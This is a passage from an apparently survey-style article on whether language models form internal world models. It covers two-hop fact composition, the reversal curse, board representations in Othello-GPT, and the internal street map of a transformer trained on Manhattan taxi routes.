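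The result was different when the second fact was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model knew more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, but answered only about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored about 65 percent. The experiment shows that a model can chain separately learned facts within a forward pass, but often fails to.

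Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a real second fact helps. They suspect that combining facts is generally difficult because of how the model represents the linking entity. In training, "Hay" is the output of one fact and the input of another, and a vector that is good for producing the word "Hay" may work poorly for looking up facts about Hay.

### What the upper layers learn

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the failure in a model they could control completely. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts. The training data also contained 273,600 two-hop questions, which combined only 95 percent of the facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own. The researchers then tested the model on four kinds of new questions.

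| First fact | Second fact | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% |
| seen only alone | practised | over 80% |
| practised | seen only alone | almost 0% |
| seen only alone | seen only alone | almost 0% |

The model had learned every fact in the test, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. Success depended on whether its training had included examples that used the second fact as a second step.

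The logit lens showed the linking entity forming at the first relation in the question by layer 5. The answer began to emerge at the second relation in later layers. To check that these later layers used the linking entity, the researchers replaced its layer 5 vector with one from a different fact about the same entity. This is like replacing the vector for Lennon from "the performer of 'Imagine'" with the one from "the husband of Yoko Ono". If the model represents Lennon the same way in both cases, it should still give the right answer.

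Early in training, this replacement usually changed the answer. The model had memorised answers to the practice questions, and its vector for an entity depended on which fact had produced it. Later, replacements from practised facts began to preserve the answer, just as the model learned to answer new questions that combined two practised facts. Replacements from facts the model had seen only on their own began to work later still, when the model also began to answer questions that used such facts as the first step. Random noise in the same place destroyed the answer. This is good evidence that the lower layers had formed a consistent representation of each entity, which is one of the properties an integrated world model needs.

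The upper layers were the bottleneck. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert that answer into a prediction. Zhang and colleagues showed this by fitting a linear map from the vectors at layer 5 to those at the last layer. The map was almost perfect for single facts but much worse for two-hop questions, for which the upper layers still had to do a lookup. Blocking attention between the relation and the entity in layers 6 to 8 barely reduced accuracy on single facts but reduced it to nearly zero on two-hop questions.

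To test this explanation, the researchers fed layer 5 vectors for an entity and a relation directly into the upper layers and trained those layers to produce the right answer. This training covered the facts that the model had seen only alone, and included no two-hop questions containing them. Accuracy on the two failing kinds of question improved substantially. Making the top four layers share the parameters of the bottom four, so that both halves could look up the same facts, also raised accuracy, to as much as 97 and 84 percent on those two kinds.

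Sharing parameters is not always enough, however. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used far fewer two-hop examples for each fact and tested the models on entities that had never served as links. Neither an ordinary eight-layer transformer nor a plain looped one answered more than 1.2 percent of these questions correctly. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a looped model's first pass often identifies the linking entity almost perfectly, but that the vector it produces for that entity is still unlike the one the model uses when the entity appears in a text.

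Zhang and Chen therefore had their models convert the first pass's prediction back into a token's ordinary vector before the second pass. Two of their three designs then answered 98 to 100 percent of the questions, which supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion about the form of the link. But these models had trained only to predict the final answer. When they had to predict every token, as language models do, one of the two designs failed completely. The other reached 78 percent on average and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts.

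### The cost of storing a fact twice

If a model's lower and upper layers can't share stored facts, the model needs two copies of any fact it uses in both. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for evidence of these copies by measuring how much information a network can hold. Earlier research had found that well-trained transformers memorise up to about 2 bits of facts per parameter. If a task makes a model store every fact twice, a model of a given size should hold only half as many facts.

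Their invented people each had 17 relations to other people, such as mother or boss, and 4 properties, such as birth city. For N people, the number of bits a model needs is

E = N log₂ N₀ + c × N × Σₐ log₂ |Vₐ|

where N₀ is the number of possible names and |Vₐ| is the number of possible values of attribute a. The first term covers the names. The second covers the facts, and the factor c depends on how the model answers two-hop questions. It is 1 if the model can use one store of facts for both steps, 2 if it needs separate stores in lower and upper layers, and 17 if it memorises the answer to every two-hop question separately.

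If there are 10,000 people and we leave out the four properties, a name takes about 39 bits and a person's 17 relations take about 226 bits. At these sizes, the three methods need very different numbers of bits.

| Method | c | Bits needed | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store, used twice | 1 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Two stores | 2 | 4.9 million | 2.5 million |
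| A separate answer for every question | 17 | 39 million | 19 million |

The researchers trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 people. They converted each model's prediction errors into bits under each assumption about the number of stores, then checked which assumption put models with nearly full memories close to the known limit. For models that had to answer directly, two stores fitted far better than the alternatives. For models that wrote out the linking person first, one store fitted best. Chain of thought feeds the linking person back into the bottom of the network, so the same layers can do both lookups.

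The measurement is rough. The single-fact models held about 1.6 bits per parameter, not 2. Under the two-store assumption, the two-hop models held close to 2, and the theory doesn't explain why they appear to have held more. Johnston and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive, partly because they tested the 2-bit limit and the two-store account at the same time.

Tests on new questions independently support the account. For example, the researchers removed every two-hop question that contained "mother" from the training data, but kept single questions about mothers. Models that had to answer immediately then failed on all two-hop questions about mothers. The same happened when the researchers held out particular people or facts from either step. The models could answer new questions only if both parts had occurred in the same positions in other two-hop questions.

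This result is stricter than that of Zhang and colleagues, whose model could eventually use a fact as the first step even if it had seen that fact only on its own. Spare capacity may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' model had far more parameters than it needed for 40,000 facts, whereas many of Johnston and colleagues' models were near capacity. Both studies found that learning a fact on its own does not make it available as a second step.

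Training may also fail to find the solution that needs less capacity, which is to store single facts and combine them. When each person had only four relations, some small models memorised every two-hop answer separately. The training data contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, so memorising a two-hop answer initially reduced the total error more than learning a single fact. By the time the models might have learned to combine facts, they had no capacity left, and learning single facts would have meant forgetting memorised answers.

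In these experiments, linear probes recovered the linking person no better from models that seemed to combine facts than from models that had memorised the answers. Zhang and colleagues, however, found the linking entity in their own model with the logit lens, so a failed probe doesn't show that a network lacks an intermediate step.

Longer chains require even more storage. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes two ways to build a transformer that follows k links in k layers. One gives each layer a feed-forward step large enough to hold the whole table of facts. The other puts every possible chain into the starting entity's vector. With 17 relations and three links, each person's vector would have to encode 17³ = 4,913 endpoints.

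### Answers that appear before the link

The experiments with invented facts support a circuit in which lower layers handle the first fact and upper layers the second. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether language models follow this order when answering questions about real facts. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four hops, and used a method called Patchscopes to see what a vector contains. They take a vector from the original question and insert it in place of a word in another prompt, one designed to make the model describe that word. If the description mentions Texas, they count Texas as readable from the vector.

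For two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the linking entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the last word of the question's subject. The answer followed, as expected, at layer 10.1, at the last word of the question. For four-hop questions, however, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first linking entity at layer 5.6. Among the questions for which both were readable, the answer came first in 37 percent of two-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 70 percent of four-hop questions.

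Liu and colleagues propose that early feed-forward steps recall many associated facts at once, including some that belong to later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the relevant one. Words near the end of a question can trigger likely answers before the model has worked through the earlier hops. If so, a step-by-step circuit would be only the most common way for the model to reach an answer.

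The averages support this less strongly than the single questions. In GPT-J, the first linking entity still came before the answer on four-hop questions, at layers 5.4 and 9.5 on average. But in Llama 3, the gap on four-hop questions shrank to 0.2 layers under one of the filters the researchers used to remove unreliable descriptions. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, where it may name a common country or city by chance. Since these are real questions, some early answers may come from the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude.

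An early answer may also have little influence. The researchers corrupted vectors in the early layers and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the last words of the question did more damage than corrupting its subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, which was more accurate, corrupting the last words did much less damage than corrupting the subject. Early answers seem to matter most in models that are worse at following the chain.

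Both models often failed even when they could give every fact in the chain if asked about each one separately. In these cases, Llama 3 correctly answered 59 percent of two-hop questions and 41 percent of four-hop questions. When it failed, the later facts were harder to read from its vectors, so it apparently did not retrieve them while processing the longer question.

### Facts that work in only one direction

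A model can also fail to use a single fact when a question reverses the order in which the training text stated it. After training on "B's mother is A", it may be unable to answer "Who is A's son?" Researchers call this the reversal curse.

The usual explanation is that a model reading "A is B" from left to right is trained to predict B from A but not A from B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a precise form of this for a simplified model whose parameters include one block for forward facts and another for reversed facts. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the model has no preference for the right answer to a reversed question.

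Researchers can now reduce the reversal curse considerably, for example by hiding words in the training text and having the model fill them in using the words on both sides. However, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only when training makes the model predict the item that a reversed question asks for. Their probes and comparisons of vectors suggest that the model then stores a separate entry for each direction, rather than one fact that it can use in both. The remedy resembles the solution to two-hop questions, in which the model stores another copy of a fact for each use.

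### Facts in the prompt and facts in the parameters

The same models can often reverse a fact easily if it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared facts given in the prompt with facts learned through finetuning, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One test used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some, the training text always gave the name before the description. The model then had to choose the right name for a description from four options.

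The model was almost always right when its prompt contained the whole training set, but did much worse than guessing after fine-tuning on the same text, when it was almost always wrong. The fine-tuned model had learned to prefer names that had followed a description in training, and these were all wrong answers in the test, so part of the difference comes from a strong bias towards familiar outputs. Prompting also did better than fine-tuning in a test with made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but by a smaller margin.

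Fine-tuning did better when the facts supported each other. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced its words with nonsense, so that the model could not rely on its earlier training. After fine-tuning on short articles about this hierarchy, the model answered reversed questions better than chance. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings are another clue that eagles are birds. Prompting still worked better overall, but neither method worked well for categories with only one fact in the training text.

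Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions about invented facts without chain of thought when both facts were in the prompt or had appeared in the same training document. When both facts are in the prompt, attention can read them directly, so the model doesn't need a copy of the second fact in its upper layers.

But a model still has to learn how to link facts in a prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models the birth years of three people and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33 percent of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about 50 percent of the time, and smaller ones did little better than guessing.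 When 500 tokens of unrelated text were mixed in, the larger models lost most of their advantage over guessing. All the models could retrieve a birth year that was stated directly.

These models had received only general training. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training. A transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters and added connections between neighbouring tokens quickly learned to follow several links when its training data included such examples.

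Lampinen and colleagues used the model's better performance with text in its prompt to improve its stored knowledge. They put the training text in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that followed from several documents, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on reversed celebrity descriptions as it had with the text in its prompt, and better on many of the hierarchy tests. This method requires no new facts, but it requires more training text because known facts have to appear in additional forms.

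## Internal board states in models trained on Othello

Nobody can list everything that an ordinary text describes, so it is hard to check whether a language model keeps a correct record of it. Othello avoids this problem because the moves so far determine the exact position, which in turn determines the legal next moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves and looked inside it for a representation of the board. Much of the current debate about world models in language models began with this experiment, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the best-known case.

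### A network that reads only moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Discs are never removed, but they may change colour many times. As with the five boxes and their swaps, the text omits most of the changes. The token "E3" gives only the square where a disc is placed, and which other discs flip depends on all the earlier moves.

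The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The input did not indicate that there was a board, that E3 was next to E4 or that two players were taking turns. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

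To test whether the network had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another network on games in which one of the four possible opening moves was never used. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so memorised move lists can't explain the result, although different openings sometimes lead to the same position.

The researchers then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks misclassified 1.7 percent at the seventh layer, compared with 26 percent on an untrained network.

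To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed its vectors at the latest move until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers can still get information about the original game from earlier positions in the text. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc. With edits at all the chosen layers, the predicted moves fitted the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of wrongly included or omitted moves fell from 2.68 without the edits to 0.12 with them. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so memorised games could not have helped, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

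### "Mine" and "theirs"

The probe was the weak point because it might have been powerful enough to work out the board on its own. Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this left her unconvinced at first.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the probes' labels. Othello-GPT predicts black's move at one token and white's at the next under the same rules, so it only has to track whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" were right more than 99 percent of the time in the later layers. The original linear probes had failed because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a weighted sum can't reverse its meaning from turn to turn.

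The table shows the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly. The nonlinear results come from Li and colleagues, and the linear ones from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023). Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained their own network of the same size.

| After layer | Black or white, linear | Black or white, nonlinear | Mine or theirs, linear |
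|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

The new labels also made edits simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the residual stream at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to disprove these findings but could not.

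The network seems to have only one such record of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) removed the directions that its linear probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, the same as guessing among three options.

### From moves to a board to legal moves

The model identifies the empty squares first, because a square is empty unless its token has already appeared. Attention heads in the first layer copy the played moves to the current position. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8 percent accuracy before this step and 98.9 percent immediately after it.

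Working out who owns each disc takes more layers. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers attend either to the current player's own moves or to the opponent's. The network also marks the discs that the latest move has just flipped. When Nanda and colleagues removed this mark from a flipped disc, the predicted moves mostly matched a board on which that disc had not flipped. The network has only eight layers, so it could not compute the board by applying each move's flips to the previous board for up to 60 moves in a row.

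Hazineh and colleagues also tested where the network uses its internal board state by editing that state one layer at a time. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the board was as readable there as in any other layer. By that point, the network has apparently already turned the board into a list of legal moves.

The vectors of a single-layer network also contained a fairly accurate board, and the network predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time, but editing its board did not change its predictions in the expected way. A four-layer network with one head per layer did use its board to predict moves.

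Even the full-sized network doesn't always rely on a complete internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30 onwards, the logit lens increasingly showed all the legal moves at a lower layer than the one where the probes first got every square right. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so cruder cues may be enough. But the board still matters at this stage, since editing it after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to combine several methods.

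### A collection of local rules

To find out how the network calculates who owns a disc, a group of student researchers examined individual units in the feed-forward steps in 2024. They found narrow rules tied to particular squares. One unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the move may have trapped the discs at B4 and C4 against one at D4. But the rule can be wrong, because it doesn't depend on who owned those discs, and the move might have trapped discs in another direction. The students' best guess was that the network only adds up many such rules, some of which contradict each other, but they could not rule out that it also learns a compact general procedure.

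Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the unit would respond. In layer 5, the sixth of eight, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 units. Many of these units detect a specific line of discs that makes a particular move legal. Replacing them with their decision trees barely affected the network's accuracy, whereas deleting them reduced it sharply.

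In a more precise test, the researchers deleted, for each square, the units that respond when one particular line makes the square legal. The probability of moving there fell by 5.7 percentage points on average when that line was present, and by 3.1 points when a different line made the same move legal. The units therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the network has other ways to reach the same prediction. About half the units in the layer did not fit a short rule. Singh and colleagues also cite work that found different mechanisms for passing changes of ownership from move to move.

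Mitchell thinks the local rules make Othello-GPT more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions using circles moving on circles, than like an orrery. Such a model gives mostly accurate answers but is hard to use for anything else. She suspects that people form more abstract models partly because they can't store so many rules. A network with millions of parameters is under less pressure to find a short description.

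The existence of local rules is weak evidence against a general procedure. A transformer with eight layers has to examine many parts of the board in parallel. It also has no built-in way to apply one rule across the board, so its feed-forward layers need separate parameters for the same pattern in each place. Even a general method would therefore look like a collection of local checks to someone examining one unit at a time. The unreliability of the individual rules is better evidence, and the network's mistakes are consistent with it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, rather than checking only its top choice. The total grew during the game and reached 7.1 percent by move 58, whereas an exact procedure should keep it close to zero throughout.

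### Whether such a board is a world model

The board representation in models trained on Othello is a world model by the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A simple function recovers the board from the model's vectors, the output does not trivially contain the board, and changing the representation changes the predictions. Only the ownership of discs counts as learned, because a linear function of the moves already shows which squares are occupied. The representation still qualifies if the model computes it with unreliable local rules, as long as the resulting board is accurate. It also meets the two conditions of Beckmann and colleagues, that the representation match the structure of the situation and that the network use it.

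Mitchell's definition requires more, and she doubts that the network could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. That test is severe because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and could not play on them without further training, however abstract its rules were. A fairer test would be to train it on the larger game and see whether it needs fewer examples than a new network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, credits the network with an internal model of both the board and the rules, though the evidence for the board is much stronger than the evidence for the rules.

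The stored board may also be more orderly than the rules that produce it. An ordinary linear probe uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these share a common structure. Their probe learns one vector rₛ for each square s and one vector f_c for each possible content c. It converts the network's vector into a matrix B and scores each combination as

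score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

so all squares have to use the same vectors for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". This probe was also about 99 percent accurate, with little more than half as many parameters. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface that reflected the rows and columns of the board, and edits based on the probe changed the predicted moves almost without error, even for several squares at once.

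Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the reduction. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so an ordinary probe needs 128 directions, not 192. Lee and colleagues' version used 52 numbers for each square and two for each possible content, which gives 52 × 2 = 104 directions. This is evidence of some shared structure, but most squares still need a direction of their own.

### Other models and other rules

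Later studies tested whether the result holds for other networks and other rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello. After training on more than 20 million random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

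The models needed a great deal of data to learn to predict legal moves. Models trained from scratch still made illegal predictions 24 to 38 percent of the time after 20,000 games, or roughly 1.2 million moves, and 8 to 16 percent of the time after two million games. Training on ordinary text first did not help, and with 20,000 games, six of the seven models did worse after it.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal vectors. After rotating one model's vectors to line up with another's, they found a similarity of 74 to 93 percent for random games in the pairs they tested. They regard this as stronger evidence than probes provide that the models learn to represent the board. However, these models were trained on only 20,000 games and still often broke the rules. They may have shared something simpler, such as a record of how far the game had progressed.

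In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) give better evidence that a network can reuse its internal board. They trained networks on 20 million games of ordinary Othello mixed with 20 million games of a variant. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. The networks largely used the same internal board for both games instead of keeping a separate one for each. Vectors from probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the internal board in a variant almost as well as vectors from probes trained on that variant.

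A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that "E3" might stand for a different square. The probes for the two versions initially had a similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes. The network had therefore learned the same arrangement of squares under both sets of names.

The same moves can lead to different boards under different rules. In a network trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and the variant in which fewer discs flip, the fourth layer's feed-forward step marks the squares where the two games' boards differ. An attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal on, and later layers use it to raise the probability of one game's moves. Chawla and colleagues edited this circuit before any move had revealed which game was being played. Among moves legal in only one of the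 two games, their edits could raise the share of probability on ordinary Othello's moves from 48 to 68 percent or reduce it to 1 percent.

This meets part of the fourth test, since one representation serves several tasks. But the networks had trained on 20 million games of each kind, so the experiment does not show that a board representation learned from one kind of game makes the next kind quicker to learn.

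### Why the network records squares it does not need

In most positions, many squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. A network trained only to predict the next move might be expected to ignore them, yet probes can read them too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by tracing how training shapes the vector at a given position. There are three routes:

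- Direct learning: the vector helps to predict the next token, so training improves it for that purpose.
- Pre-caching: attention at later positions reads the vector, so errors in later predictions also shape it.
- Circuit sharing: every position uses the same parameters, so a calculation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it is not.

The researchers trained a network on Othello, then repeated the training with the same data in the same order. At each step, they divided the change to the parameters into direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing, and measured how far each part moved the record of a square towards its final form. For squares that affected the next move, direct learning contributed between 2.9 and 12.4 units (a 95 percent confidence interval). For squares that did not, its contribution was indistinguishable from zero. For these squares, pre-caching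 contributed 0.6 to 3.1 units and circuit sharing 2.9 to 9.9, so the network records them mostly because it runs the same calculation everywhere.

Probes read these squares less accurately than the relevant ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. This helps explain why other researchers have found the network's internal board fragile, particularly when two different positions allow the same next moves. Training only indirectly rewards the network for distinguishing such positions.

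Pre-caching matters more in ordinary language. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories and blocked pre-caching by preventing errors at later words from influencing what the model computed at earlier ones. The prediction error rose from 2.53 to 3.29, roughly halving the typical probability of the right token. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well as before, so much of what these models gain from pre-caching must be something other than simple grammar. One candidate is a record of the story's progress, since pre-caching did help the models learn how far into the story a word was.

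### How far the result extends to language

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn more than surface regularities in its input. It does not show that a model trained on ordinary text will do so, because a world model is unusually easy to learn and unusually useful in Othello. The moves are a complete and accurate record of the game, and the board alone determines which moves are legal. A story leaves out most facts about the situation it describes, may contain lies, and continues in ways that depend on grammar and style as well as events.

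Researchers also knew what to look for, but still chose the wrong labels at first. If they had only tried labelling the discs black and white, the linear probe results would have suggested that the network barely represented the board. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model should record about a story, or in what terms, so a failed probe is weaker evidence that a representation is missing there than it is in Othello.

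The evidence for an internal board state is weaker in networks trained on games between people, which resemble ordinary text more than random games do. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.2 percent of the time, and even their best nonlinear probes misclassified about 9.4 percent of squares. The smaller amount of data alone could explain these errors. But Yuan and Søgaard's models made fewer illegal predictions after a similar number of championship games (about 4 to 6 percent when trained from scratch) than after 200,000 random ones (14 to 21 percent). Expert players repeat familiar openings and patterns, so a network can often predict a legal move without representing the whole board. People's writing also repeats familiar patterns, so a language model has many chances to predict the next word correctly without an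 accurate record of the situation.

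## Street maps and orbits: accurate prediction and failure under changed conditions

In 2024, an experiment with taxi routes seemed to contradict the Othello result. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. The models almost always chose legal turns, but the map the researchers reconstructed from their routes contained many streets that don't exist. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the models gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". Two years later, however, Beckmann and colleagues examined the inside of one of these models and found an accurate map.

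### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gives an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", followed by an end marker. The text never states where the taxi is after a move, so the model has to work out the position from the moves, as Othello-GPT does.

One model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. A second trained on 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers added random traffic delays, and a third trained on 91 million random walks. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96 to 99 percent of the models' routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

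Legal moves are easy to predict, however. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore designed a stricter check, the compression test. Suppose one taxi drives north and then east, and another starts at the same place and drives east and then north. Both reach the same corner and have the same destination, two blocks further east. A model with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations after either route. The researchers sample a continuation from the model after one route, then check the probability it assigns to each of those moves after the other route. The probabilities in this example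 are invented.

| Next move | Probability after "N, E" | Probability after "E, N" |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| end | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The second move falls below the threshold of 0.01, so this pair of routes fails. In the real test, the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair, and a pair failed if even one move fell below the threshold. The random-walk model passed for 50 percent of pairs, the shortest-path model for 10 percent and the traffic model for 5 percent. A companion test checks whether a model allows different continuations in different situations. The random-walk model scored at least 99 percent on that test, and the others scored between 20 and 37 percent.

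The compression test is strict. Thirty continuations of 20 moves contain 600 moves, so a pair would fail 45 percent of the time even if only one move in a thousand fell below the threshold. The results also depend on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model passed 99 percent of the time, but it also allowed many impossible continuations, and its ability to tell situations apart fell sharply.

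### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues had a model generate 6,400 routes between random places, then drew the map those routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an impossible move, the program added the new street that let the route continue legally for longest. The random-walk model's map had streets that left an intersection in the wrong direction and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, the researchers randomly changed moves in valid routes at the model's own error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the model's map.

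They also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid when the replacements were random.

| Moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path model | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random-walk model | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When each replacement was the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, the random-walk model's score at a 75 percent detour rate fell to 51 percent. MIT quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy drops from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent if 1 percent of streets are closed. Only the models trained on shortest routes, with or without traffic, were this fragile. The random-walk model handled ten times as many detours with no loss of accuracy.

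### An accurate map inside the model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the model's vectors over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. The result is a direction, or feature, that stands for that intersection. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current vector. At layer 18, for 99.6 percent of intersections, this method was correct on at least nine out of ten visits.

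They then tested whether the model uses these features by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but in a different direction, and had the taxi drive to one. They subtracted that intersection's feature from the layer 11 vector and added the feature of the other. If the model relies on this information, it should choose the move that leads to the destination from the other intersection. In 200 trials, it did so 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they used features of random intersections and never when they made no edit. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94 percent of the intersections tested.

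A map must include the streets between intersections as well as the intersections themselves. Applied to the intersection features, the logit lens recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 percent of them. To test whether the model also represents where each street leads, the researchers put an intersection's feature into an otherwise neutral prompt, followed it with a move, and measured which other intersection's feature grew most. The correct intersection's feature grew most for 76.6 percent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 percent. In a separate test, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight directions to predict the next intersection. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections not in their training data.

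The model computes the taxi's position partly from the positions it stored at earlier moves. When the researchers erased positions from the vectors of all earlier moves, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8 percent of the time, down from 99.8 percent, on rides of about 30 moves. Keeping the last six positions raised this to 91.7 percent. Erasing the moves instead of the positions made almost no difference. This method is closer to a running record than anything Li, Guo and Andreas found in networks that tracked rearrangements. But a ride can have more moves than the model has layers, so some updates must cover several moves at once.

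To get to the destination, the model must also select among the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass", a plane within the vector space in which the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went roughly that way. When they deleted it, more than 99 percent of moves remained legal, but the taxi reached only 23 percent of distant destinations, down from 94 percent.

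### Losing its place on a correct map

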